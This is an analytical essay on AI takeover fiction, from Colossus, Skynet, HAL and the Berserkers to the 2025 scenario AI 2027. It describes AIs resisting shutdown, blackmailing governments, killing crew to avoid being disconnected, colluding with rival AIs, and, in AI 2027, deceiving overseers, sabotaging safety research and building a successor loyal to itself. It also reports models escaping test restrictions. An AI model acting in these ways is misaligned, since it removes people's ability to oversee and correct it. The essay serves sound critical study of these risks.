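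Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes the President's announcement that the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine" since eight o'clock that morning. It also quotes the most important fact about the design, that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it is running. In the film, the computer has its own nuclear reactor, and a radioactive moat keeps people out.

The government makes the handover irrevocable because nuclear deterrence works only if the enemy believes that an attack will bring a counterattack. An enemy might gamble that a president would hesitate, or might bribe, threaten or kill whoever held the off switch. Neither approach works if no human can stop the computer. (In *WarGames* (1983), a film that later influenced US policy, the air force automates its missiles because too many officers refuse to turn their keys in a drill.) The government also expects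 an unemotional computer to be less likely than a frightened general to start a war by mistake. The lack of an off switch makes Colossus a convincing deterrent, but it also prevents its makers from correcting it. Sledge similarly sealed the humanoids' Central to keep bad people from misusing it.

This decision makes the rest of the story possible, because people could have recovered from all their later mistakes if they had kept a way to take the missiles back.

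A critical essay on the film *Colossus* points out that viewers have to accept that both superpowers irrevocably gave up control of their missiles, and it calls the American President "bizarrely complacent". But the premise is less absurd than it looks. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. They rejected it and instead built Perimeter, which leaves the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

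### The link with Guardian

Colossus's first message is a warning: "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The Soviet Union has built a defence computer called Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large project but did not know what it was. Forbin remarks that Colossus may be "built better than we thought". Each computer asks for a link to the other, and both governments agree. The American President hopes to learn what Guardian can do.

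The computers begin with simple multiplication, which amuses everyone. Soon they exchange mathematics that no human understands, in a language of their own. The two leaders fear that military secrets are leaking, so they cut the link.

Colossus and Guardian demand that the leaders restore the link between them. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Neither computer will shoot down the missile aimed at its own country until the link is restored. In the film, the leaders restore it in time to save Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The American government tells reporters that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, while the Soviet government blames a meteorite. These lies also protect Colossus, because the public doesn't learn that there is anything to resist.

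If the governments had refused to link the two computers, they would probably have faced the same threat a few days earlier, because the computers already had the missiles they later used to get the link back. The link did put both arsenals on the same side, leaving a threatened country with no one to ask for help, whereas two separate computers might have deterred each other.

### Why the threats work

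Colossus has no robots or police, so it can't directly force anyone to do anything and rules by bargaining instead. People obey because they expect disobeying to be worse, and the computer's situation makes it very good at convincing them of this.

Colossus's threat to destroy one town is much easier to believe, especially after it has destroyed one, than a threat to destroy the whole world, which would leave it with nobody to govern or to service its missiles. It loses almost nothing by firing each missile. The leaders have no comparable threat to make in return, because they can only cut the link, and they have just seen that doing so leads to missile strikes. Colossus also keeps its side of the bargain by shooting down the missile heading for Texas once it has the link back, so people learn that obeying it protects them.

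It also makes its demands one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile strike would do 100 units of damage and that the leaders see a 50% chance of a strike if they refuse a demand. Refusing then means an average loss of 50 units, so if giving in means losing only 10, they should give in. The same calculation applies to each later demand. After eleven demands they have lost 110 units, more than the strike would have destroyed, and giving in to the twelfth still looks better than refusing. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this method of taking a little at a time, known as salami tactics, in *Arms and Influence*, published in the same year as Jones's novel.

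The usual advice for dealing with a human blackmailer is to refuse the first demand and accept the damage, because he may then give up or the police may catch him. This advice is much weaker against Colossus, which has thousands of missiles and can't be arrested, so the leaders could lose city after city and still have no way to stop it.

### The failed resistance

People have one advantage because Colossus needs them to maintain its weapons. Forbin secretly meets Guardian's designer (Kupri in the novel, Kuprin in the film) to discuss disarming the missiles or otherwise regaining control. The computers find out, and in the film Soviet agents kill Kuprin to prevent a missile strike on Moscow.

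Colossus then watches Forbin day and night through cameras and microphones. He persuades it that he needs private hours with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages. In the film, programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program. The attempt fails, and Colossus orders their execution. Meanwhile, technicians start replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes, a job the governments expect to take three years. When Colossus orders the missiles re-aimed at countries outside its control, the conspirators celebrate because the work gives them an excuse to open every missile much sooner.

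Colossus has been watching the sabotage all along. In the film it detonates two missiles, one in each country, killing thousands of people. In the novel it detonates a warhead the technicians have tampered with, and then a Soviet missile destroys Los Angeles.

The plan to disarm the missiles is still the best one in the story. It leaves the impregnable computer alone and attacks the only thing that makes people obey it. But disarming almost all of the missiles would not have been enough. If there were 1,000 and the technicians had disarmed 950 before Colossus acted, it would still have had 50 to punish them with. They needed to keep the plan secret from a machine that could watch everyone at once until they had disarmed the last missile.

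### Peace under Colossus

In the film, shortly before it detonates the two missiles, Colossus addresses the world on television as the "voice of world control". TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes Colossus's offer of "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Colossus promises to deal with famine, overpopulation and disease. It also orders the construction of a larger computer that will occupy all of Crete in the film and the Isle of Wight in the novel, forcing the inhabitants to leave.

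Colossus regards all this as success. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it says in the version quoted by RetroZap's *Colossus*, and it has prevented war. Strange Horizons argues that its aim requires absolute power, because people cause wars and it can't guarantee peace without controlling them. That depends on which wars Colossus must prevent. It could prevent a nuclear war between the superpowers just by keeping both arsenals and never firing them, but to prevent every war forever, it would have to watch every army and stop anyone from disarming it or building a rival. Its makers set no limit on how far it should go. It also appears to judge its success by the number of wars, not deaths, so it can destroy a city without counting that as a failure.

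Colossus tells Forbin that freedom is an illusion, that he would be better off under its rule than under other people's, and that in time he will come to love Colossus. Forbin answers "Never!" in the film, but the novel ends less certainly, with "Never?"

The second novel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), partly bears out the prediction. As Dellinger summarises it, a religious sect worships Colossus five years later, although the computer carries out cruel experiments to learn about human emotions. In one of them, an artist gives his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*. Forbin helps to wipe the computer's memory, using instructions sent by Martians, and then discovers that Colossus had been preparing to defend the Earth against them. The story is a fair warning about dependence, because people may overthrow a machine ruler and find that nobody else knows how to do its job.

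### Skynet's handover and attack

In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, describes Skynet as a defence network "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says it became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains the handover better. The company Cyberdyne Systems supplies computers that fly the air force's stealth bombers without crews. The bombers perform perfectly, and Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns very quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its frightened operators try to switch it off. It launches missiles at Russia because, as *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) explains, it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy the people trying to shut it down.

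This handover is more believable than the one in *Colossus* because nobody has to give up everything in a single speech. Each success makes the next step look reasonable. Years of perfect flights show that the computers can fly the bombers, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of what a far more capable computer will do when somebody tries to turn it off.

### Resisting shutdown

Skynet's resistance to shutdown is the most plausible part of its behaviour. A computer could resist shutdown without fearing death. Suppose a defence computer's only aim is to stop as many incoming missiles as possible. It expects to stop 95 out of 100 if it stays on, and it expects its operators to stop 60 if they switch it off and take over. It therefore expects a shutdown to let 35 more missiles through, which gives it a reason to resist. Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning that the computer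 pursues it because it serves another goal. A computer that forecast the weather would have the same instrumental goal.

The reasoning holds only if the computer understands that people might switch it off, cares about results after that moment, and has some means of interfering. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, notes that some theorists expect self-preservation to be a basic drive or to emerge without anyone programming it, but that the best-known argument for this makes several assumptions. A designer could try to make one of these assumptions false, for example by giving the computer a stronger reason to accept a shutdown order than to stop missiles. Researchers have tested whether real AI models accept such orders.

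A computer can also resist shutdown without violence. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a virus. The heroes arrive to destroy its central computer and learn that it doesn't have one. A machine with copies in thousands of places can't be stopped by switching off one computer, and it can spread that widely before anyone suspects it has a reason to.

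Skynet's choice of nuclear war is harder to defend. It needs electricity, spare parts and factories, and the war would destroy most of them along with the people who run them. To keep working, it could have threatened its operators, as Colossus does, or waited until they couldn't manage without it. But Colossus has time to negotiate because nobody can reach it, while Skynet may be only minutes from disconnection. A machine that already controls the missiles might therefore strike first if people can still switch it off. It would be safer to find out whether the machine accepts being switched off before connecting it to any weapons.

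### Self-awareness, robots and the long war

Becoming self-aware doesn't give a machine a reason to kill anyone. What it does with the knowledge that it exists depends on what it already wants. The physicist David Deutsch expects machines with general intelligence to be self-aware only because they will be able to understand many subtle things, including themselves. Self-awareness could still matter, because a computer that doesn't know it exists can't plan to prevent its own shutdown. This might explain why Skynet resists on 29 August and not on 4 August, but its motive comes from the operators' attempt to shut it down.

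Like Hawking, Eden thinks the danger is indifference, and that writers who expect malice imagine human traits "popping into existence" in a machine. This criticism fits the first *Terminator* film well, since Reese doesn't explain why a defence computer would see its own side as the enemy. It fits *Terminator 2* slightly less well, because Skynet reacts to a real threat in that film.

The robots are also a strange choice of weapon. Skynet sends metal skeletons in human form, some covered in living flesh, to shoot the survivors one at a time. The disguise makes sense for getting into a hidden shelter, but humanoid robots with rifles are a slow way to kill a species. A machine trying to exterminate people would more likely use a disease. The human shape helps the film, however, because an actor can play the robot and a hero can fight it.

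People win the war against Skynet in 2029, when John Connor's resistance destroys its defences 32 years after the nuclear attack. Skynet can invent a time machine but can't defeat people who live in ruins and have no industry. If Skynet is as capable as the films suggest, it should have won quickly, and if it is weak enough to lose to the survivors, it shouldn't have been able to invent a time machine. Bostrom's good-story bias applies here, because a quick and total human defeat would leave little story to tell.

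The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has complained that *The Terminator* and similar films don't match what researchers know about how people build AI now or will build it in the foreseeable future. His criticism concerns the films' engineering and doesn't mean he thinks AI is harmless. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which assesses loss of control at length. *Terminator 2* has aged well in one respect, since its machines run on neural networks that learn. Developers now build AI in roughly this way, and what it learns sometimes surprises them, but they don't see it suddenly become self-aware and start a war, as Skynet does in the film.

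### AM and HAL

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to run a world war too complicated for people. The computers link up, as Colossus and Guardian do, and become a single mind called AM. AM hates people for giving it a mind and nothing to do with it except wage war. It kills all but five of them and keeps those five alive underground to torture them forever. The narrator, Ted, finally kills the other four out of mercy, and AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't hurt itself. The story is a weak forecast, because nothing about a war computer's job would give it such a grievance, even if it were capable of one, and an indifferent machine would have no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer. But it shows that a takeover could end in something worse than extinction, and that a machine's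 interest in people can be worse for them than its indifference.

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a better reason to kill. HAL has to give the astronauts on its spaceship accurate information, but it also has orders to hide their mission's true purpose from them. Rojas quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". The finished film leaves this less clear. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, and astronauts Frank Poole and Dave Bowman plan to disconnect HAL. It reads their lips, kills Poole and three sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission is too important for them to jeopardise. Like Skynet, HAL attacks when people plan to turn it off, but its motive is its assignment, not a general hostility to people. Bowman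 gets in anyway and removes HAL's memory units by hand, which he can do only because the designers put them within a person's reach.

Rojas compares HAL with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI gave persistence as one cause, since some models kept trying riskier methods on tasks they apparently couldn't solve. The parallel is loose, because the models had no secret orders and nobody was about to disconnect them, but it supports the point that a machine can break through restraints because it is pursuing a task, without resenting anybody.

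### What governments have promised

Governments have publicly rejected giving computers control of nuclear weapons, the decision that starts both *Colossus* and *Terminator 2*. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them.

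Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further on weapons and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

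A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more, and correctly reported a false alarm. He could overrule the computer because he had a reason to doubt it and a few minutes to think. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation, and has never known the computer to be wrong, will probably just approve it.

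The promises about nuclear weapons would rule out Colossus. They offer less protection against the route in *Terminator 2*, where the air force automates its bombers first and the missiles last. Each country would also have difficulty checking that the other was keeping its word, since a control room with a human in the loop may look much like one without.

### The four questions

For *Colossus*:

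1. *What does the story assume?* A computer controls the missiles, nobody can switch it off, and it will kill people to prevent war.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* Yes, and it happens on the morning of the President's announcement. It would not if every launch still needed officers to turn their keys, because then they could refuse.
3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* Forbin's pretended affair does. Guardian makes the takeover faster and more dramatic, but Colossus could have made its threats with the American missiles alone.
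4. *What survives if the details change?* A computer that controlled a continent's electricity could bargain in the same way, as long as it could cause blackouts and nobody could replace it.

For Skynet:

1. *What does the story assume?* A computer runs a country's nuclear forces without human decisions, keeps learning, and can launch missiles faster than its operators can disconnect it.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* It does if the computer has a goal that shutdown would frustrate and no stronger reason to accept being switched off. The extermination of humanity doesn't follow, because the computer could stay on without it.
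3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The moment of awakening, the humanoid robots and the winnable war do. So does time travel, which even supplies Skynet's technology: Filmsite notes that Cyberdyne bases its new chip on one salvaged from the first Terminator.
4. *What survives if the details change?* In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but a different military AI called Legion turns on people instead. Armed forces would still have the same reasons to automate their weapons, whichever company built the computer.

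## Machines against all living things in The Invincible and the Berserker stories

Colossus and Skynet turn on their builders. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) and Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, the builders died long ago, and the machines threaten anything alive. Lem's machines have no purpose, while Saberhagen's are still carrying out an order from a forgotten war.

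### The lost expedition

The *Invincible* is a heavily armed spaceship with a crew of 83. It lands on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*, which vanished there eight years earlier. *Errare Humanum Est*, a scholarly chapter on the novel, lists the puzzles the crew meets. Nothing lives on land, yet the sea is full of life below 150 yards. The fish can sense tiny changes in a magnetic field. Some ruins look like a city but resemble no human settlement. The *Condor* is still standing, but its hull is strangely pitted and its interior is wrecked. Its crew died with plenty of food on board, and somebody had bitten into the soap.

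The cause is tiny metal machines, which the men call flies. A single fly is harmless, but when something disturbs them, the flies gather into a black cloud and produce a powerful electromagnetic field. As TV Tropes' *The Invincible* explains, the field wipes the memory of anything with a central nervous system, and survivors have to relearn even the most basic things. The *Condor*'s crew starved because they no longer knew what food was. The fish have survived because they can sense the flies and avoid them.

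Dr Lauda, one of the scientists, proposes an explanation. Millions of years ago, a ship from another star system landed on Regis III. Its crew died, but its robots kept working and built more robots, with small changes from one generation to the next. The robots competed with the planet's animals and with each other, and the flies are descended from the winners. Unlike Samuel Butler's machines, which also evolve, the robots on Regis III did so without people choosing which ones to copy.

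Natural selection needs only copies that vary in ways that affect how many further copies there will be. Lem doesn't explain how one metal fly could build another. In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, Hayles remarks that Lem does the minimum here, and that the mathematician John von Neumann, faced with a similar problem, imagined metal parts floating on a lake and assembling themselves.

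### Why the small machines won

The first reason is energy. The robots on Regis III came to run on sunlight, and Hayles points out that a smaller machine needs less of it. A smaller machine also collects more sunlight for its weight. If a machine covered in solar cells becomes ten times as long but keeps its shape, its surface grows a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold, so each gram of metal gets a tenth as much light.

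Small machines also recover better from losses. As an invented example, suppose the same metal could make one giant robot or a million flies. An attack that destroys the giant leaves no machines, but one that destroys 99% of the flies leaves 10,000. If each fly, including the new ones, builds one copy a day, there will be 1.28 million after a week.

A fly doesn't need much of a brain either. Computer simulations of fish schools show that each fish responds only to the four or five nearest to it, following rules that take up a few lines of code. The fish closest to a predator turns, its neighbours turn with it, and soon the whole school has dodged. Intelligence takes more time and effort to develop, and humans need a long childhood and a great deal of care before they can contribute much.

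On Regis III intelligence is also a weakness, because the flies attack by destroying memories and an intelligent machine has more of them to lose. The crew discovers this after sending out the Cyclops, an unmanned vehicle with an antimatter cannon. The Cyclops burns huge numbers of flies before their field scrambles its electronic brain. The vehicle then heads back towards the *Invincible*, still dangerous, and the crew has to destroy it even though it is their best weapon.

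The case for tiny machines would be weaker without this weapon. On Earth, bacteria are numerous, hard to wipe out and need few resources, but elephants also exist, because a large body can reach food that a small one can't. Lem shows that selection *can* favour mindless machines over brilliant ones, which is enough to refute the view that evolution always leads to greater intelligence. He returned to the idea in *Golem XIV*, whose supercomputer observes that evolution does not always replace worse technical solutions with better ones (Jarzębski, 2006, *Modele ewolucji u Lema*, "Models of evolution in Lem").

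### Rohan among the flies

Four men are still missing after the fighting and are almost certainly dead. The captain, Horpach, leaves it to his first officer, Rohan, to decide whether to risk another life looking for them. Hayles contrasts the crew, who believe that every person is unique and that nobody should be abandoned, with the swarm, where any fly can replace any other, so losing one doesn't matter.

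Rohan goes himself, wearing a device that hides his brain activity. He finds some of the men dead and walks among the flies unharmed, because they react to threats and he no longer looks like one. He has already compared the plans to destroy the swarm to the Persian king Xerxes ordering his men to whip the sea. He concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us" and wants people to leave the planet as it is, which is a moral judgement as well as an admission of defeat.

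The flies have not taken over humanity, because people can leave Regis III, which the planet's land animals could not do. The flies don't rule the planet in the way that Colossus rules the Earth, since they make no decisions about anyone, but the result is the same for a creature that can't leave.

### The Berserkers

Unlike Lem's tiny machines, Saberhagen's are enormous. The first story, *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), describes a fortress almost as wide as New Jersey that can reduce the surface of a planet to dust and steam in two days. Unknown warlords built it and many others like it, and gave them a basic command to destroy every living thing they met. Both sides in the warlords' war are extinct, but the machines, which people call berserkers, have continued across the galaxy. In the later stories, their bases build new ones.

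Berserkers, like landmines, are weapons that stay active after their war ends. Landmines kill farmers decades after the armies have gone home, but each one stays where it is and can explode only once. A berserker repairs itself, learns its enemies' languages and looks for more targets, so it becomes more dangerous after the war than it was during it.

The builders also made the berserker's tactics random. People in the stories believe it chooses them by the decay of radioactive atoms, which nobody can predict even in theory. This keeps an enemy from preparing for the next move, but a machine that chooses at random will sometimes choose badly. In *Without a Thought*, the berserker lets a helpless ship survive when an attack would certainly have succeeded.

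The pilot of that ship, Del Murray, has to keep the berserker occupied until a third human ship arrives. The berserker has a weapon that leaves both people and computers unable to plan. To test whether the weapon is working, it challenges Del to a simplified game of checkers by radio. Del's only companion is Newton, an animal that can follow instructions but can't understand a game.

Del prepares a couple of hundred small boxes, each showing a position on the board with possible moves marked by coloured arrows. Every box holds six beads of each colour. Newton finds the box that matches the board, takes out a bead without looking, and makes the move of that colour. After a loss he throws away all the beads he used, and after any other result he puts them back. Bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes. Newton loses the first four games, but by the end every game is a draw, and the berserker,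 which thinks it is facing a working mind, doesn't attack. (The computer scientist Donald Michie had built a similar learning machine from matchboxes in 1961, to play noughts and crosses.)

Newton's boxes learn much as the machines on Regis III evolved. Moves vary, the losing ones disappear, and good play builds up without anyone understanding it. The boxes and the flies also both survive a weapon aimed at minds, because neither has a mind.

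### People who serve the machines

A berserker's orders are to kill all life, but they don't require it to kill everyone at once. Dark Worlds Quarterly singles out "Goodlife" (December 1963), about a man whom a berserker has kept alive. "Goodlife" is also the machines' word for people who serve them, and everyone else is "badlife". Some serve out of fear, and in later stories others worship the machines.

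Keeping human servants makes sense for a machine with this goal, because a human spy can enter a city that would fire on a berserker, and sparing one life may help to end millions. The servants gain much less. Colossus offers peace to people who obey, but the berserker tells Del that if he plays well enough, "I will not kill you right away", and it could not honestly promise its servants more.

### The Great Silence

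Scientists have used the Berserkers to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin reviewed the problem in *The Great Silence* (1983). He explains that if travel between the stars is possible at all, other species or their machines should have spread through the whole Galaxy by now.

The argument depends on how quickly self-copying probes multiply. If one probe builds two new ones at its first stop, and each of those does the same, the 37th generation has about 137 billion probes, more than one for every star by the lower estimates for the Galaxy. Travel takes up most of the time. Settlers would spread more slowly than probes, but Brin's *Xenology* cites a calculation that even they could fill the Galaxy in 60 million years, about one seventy-fifth of the Earth's age, in ships moving at no more than a tenth of the speed of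 light.

Many explanations of the silence require every advanced species to lose interest in expanding, or agree to leave young planets alone, for as long as it lasts. Brin objects that species will behave differently from one another unless something forces them to be alike. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) calls this the principle of non-exclusiveness.

Brin supposes that a paranoid species, perhaps one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, adds bombs to its self-copying probes and orders them to home in on any unfamiliar radio signal. "It need only happen once", he writes, and every later civilisation dies soon after discovering radio. *The Berserker Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes the passage at length. According to Science Frontiers, Brin concluded that only two explanations fit everything astronomers had observed without assuming that all species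 are alike. One is deadly probes, and the other is that settlers ruin the planets they occupy and then die out.

Brin designed the probes to leave nothing to observe, so the hypothesis gains little support from fitting the observations. It could be true, but we would find the same silence if nobody else had ever existed.

### Where are the machines?

If berserkers fill the Galaxy, as the hypothesis proposes to explain why it seems empty, they should have reached the Sun too, but we have not seen any. Universe Today describes a similar objection by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, who calculated in 2013 that even slowly multiplying berserkers would very probably have found and destroyed humanity already.

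Saberhagen's version is vulnerable to this objection. His machines destroy all life, and Earth has had life for more than three billion years. Only people on a planet the machines had missed could discuss the question, but the machines would have had to keep missing Earth for an extremely long time.

Probes that wait for a radio signal are harder to rule out. Brin credits this version to the novelist Gregory Benford, and notes that broadcasts of *I Love Lucy*, which began on American television in 1951, cannot be recalled. A machine *d* light years away would pick up the programme after *d* years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, take another 10*d* years to get here. It could have arrived in the 75 years since 1951 only if 11*d* were less than 75, which means starting within about seven light years. Very few stars are that close. But if the probes have reached every star, one should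 be waiting in the Solar System, and it would have had plenty of time to act.

Brin writes that the asteroids look untouched. This is fair evidence that machines have not mined them on a huge scale, but not that there is no dormant probe among them, since spacecraft have seen only a few asteroids up close. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that probes run by a careful AI would multiply slowly and make little noise. Such probes would be hard to notice, but they would not be much like berserkers.

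Perhaps nobody builds the machines. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that any sensible civilisation would prevent self-copying probes, because they might consume the Galaxy, and would destroy any that it found. Brin replied that one reckless species is enough. This counts against the idea that the probes would never be built, but less against the idea that they would be destroyed, because the reckless species would also have to start before the others were ready to stop it.

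### Copying errors

The machines might also break down. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that no machine can copy itself perfectly and that errors build up with each copy until the probes stop working. Many civilisations might then exist, each surrounded by a small sphere of probes that never reaches anyone else.

Self-replicating probes would copy themselves imperfectly, but so do bacteria, which have lasted for billions of years because the worst copies die and the others carry on. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that probes could also protect their instructions from accumulating errors, and that they will keep spreading as long as they multiply faster than they fail. If each probe makes two copies and 60% of the copies work, each generation has 1.2 times as many working probes as the last. If only 40%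 work, each generation has 0.8 times as many, and the line dies out.

Errors might instead produce a predator, a probe that stops recognising other probes as its own kind and starts using them for parts. Calculations suggest that such predators wouldn't destroy enough of the other probes to explain why none have arrived. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that a predator that appears on one side of the Galaxy can't catch the probes already heading for the other side. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) modelled predators and prey moving between neighbouring stars, and many of the prey survived.

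The models come from biology, where foxes multiply when there are plenty of rabbits, eat too many of them, and then starve until the rabbits recover. In the simplest version the two populations rise and fall with a period of

T = 2π√(τ₁τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the typical times that prey and predators take to multiply. If these were 100 and 400 years, a cycle would last about 1,260 years. Neither population disappears, so the missing probes still need an explanation.

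### A lost purpose and no purpose

Copying errors also connect the two kinds of story. Berserkers can keep following their command for millions of years only if every new machine receives it intact. Copies that lost the command would put all their metal and energy into building more of themselves instead of hunting, so they would soon outnumber the others unless the others found and destroyed them. A fleet of berserkers that copied itself carelessly might therefore end up as something like the flies of Regis III, which kill whatever disturbs them and ignore everything else.

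People would have to deal with a berserker and the swarm in different ways. A berserker has a goal and makes plans, so Del can fool it by working out what it wants to know. But he can't persuade it to leave him alone, and retreating would be a disaster for the nearest colony, because it would give the berserker time to find another planet. The swarm has no intentions, so nobody can fool it that way. It does leave people alone if they keep quiet or go away, so Horpach's retreat is sensible.

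In *R.U.R.* and "The Second Renaissance" people can blame themselves for exploiting their servants. In *The Invincible* and the Berserker stories, the victims have done nothing to the machines. The berserkers' builders were at fault for releasing a weapon they couldn't recall, but the species it kills never met them. The land animals of Regis III had even less to do with what killed them. A peaceful species is in as much danger as a cruel one, and probably in more if it has no weapons.

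### The four questions

For *The Invincible*:

1. *What does the story assume?* Robots can build varied copies of themselves from local materials, they run on sunlight, and nobody supervises them for millions of years.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* It does for the builders' original designs, since selection keeps whatever multiplies best, whether or not anyone wanted it. That the winners are tiny and mindless depends on the shortage of energy and on a weapon that destroys memories.
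3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The *Condor* gives the crew a mystery to solve, and the four missing men give Rohan a reason to walk into the canyon. The flies would be there without either.
4. *What survives if the details change?* Any machines that copy themselves with variations, on a planet or in a computer network, may drift away from the purpose they were built for without ever acquiring another.

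For the Berserker stories:

1. *What does the story assume?* A weapon can repair and copy itself, its order to kill has no end date, and nobody alive can cancel it.
2. *Does the loss of control follow from those assumptions?* Yes, from the moment the builders release it. It would not if the order expired after a certain time or if the copies needed a part that only the builders could supply.
3. *Which steps serve only the plot?* The game of checkers does, and so do the random tactics, which give people a chance to win. A berserker that always made its best move would be a much worse enemy and a shorter story.
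4. *What survives if the details change?* A smaller weapon with a narrower target, such as a drone that hunts anyone in a certain uniform, would still outlast its war if it could refuel itself and nobody could call it off.

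## Takeover scenarios written as forecasts in 2025

In 2025, two groups of writers who work on AI published takeover stories about the near future. Unlike Fred Saberhagen with his berserker stories, they wanted readers to judge them as arguments about a real danger. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) appeared online in April and describes the next few years almost month by month. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in September and includes an undated takeover story in the middle of a longer argument. Gwern Branwen's 2022 story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", better known as "Clippy", was a forerunner of both. In it, an AI escapes from an ordinary training run and destroys humanity, and the text links to real research throughout.

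### OpenBrain and its agents

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research, because the company that automates research first will improve fastest. The story measures the speedup from AI with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain discovers as much about better training methods in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

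| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a fast but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

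In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 only quadruple the pace of research, because ideas need testing and the company has a limited number of computers for experiments. Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2, so DeepCent is never far behind.

Agent-3 also stops reasoning in English and instead passes itself strings of numbers that people can't read but that carry far more information. OpenBrain catches it lying less often as training continues, but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

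Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trains it. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a few checkable subjects, the training can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of succeeding at tasks, advancing AI research and gaining influence, and it regards the company's rules much as an impatient chief executive regards red tape. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, which happens daily, but the copies as a group aim to stay in operation because this helps them achieve their other goals.

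OpenBrain has asked Agent-4 to design its successor, Agent-5, which is supposed to follow the company's rules. Agent-4 intends to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead, so it has no reason to escape and doesn't try to.

### The committee's vote

OpenBrain's safety researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its mind to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, the public is furious, and the government joins OpenBrain's managers on an oversight committee. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

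In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then gains power by being an excellent adviser and lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control, though the mood at the time is very optimistic.

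The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own armed forces that the other side is building terrible weapons, and both countries hand over more of their defence to the AIs. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor will replace them both. The treaty is a bargain between the machines, similar to the alliance of Colossus and Guardian. People enjoy great wealth until mid-2030, when the new AI kills them with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories. By then the AIs have been out of human control for two and a half years.

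In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory so the copies can't coordinate, and with outside help they find proof that Agent-4 has been deceiving them. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new models that reason in plain English. The US government gives OpenBrain the use of rival companies' computers, which preserves America's lead while the researchers take more care. The new models become superintelligent and stay loyal. China's AI doesn't stay loyal, and it makes a deal without its government's knowledge. Humanity survives and spreads into space, though a small committee holds an alarming amount of power.

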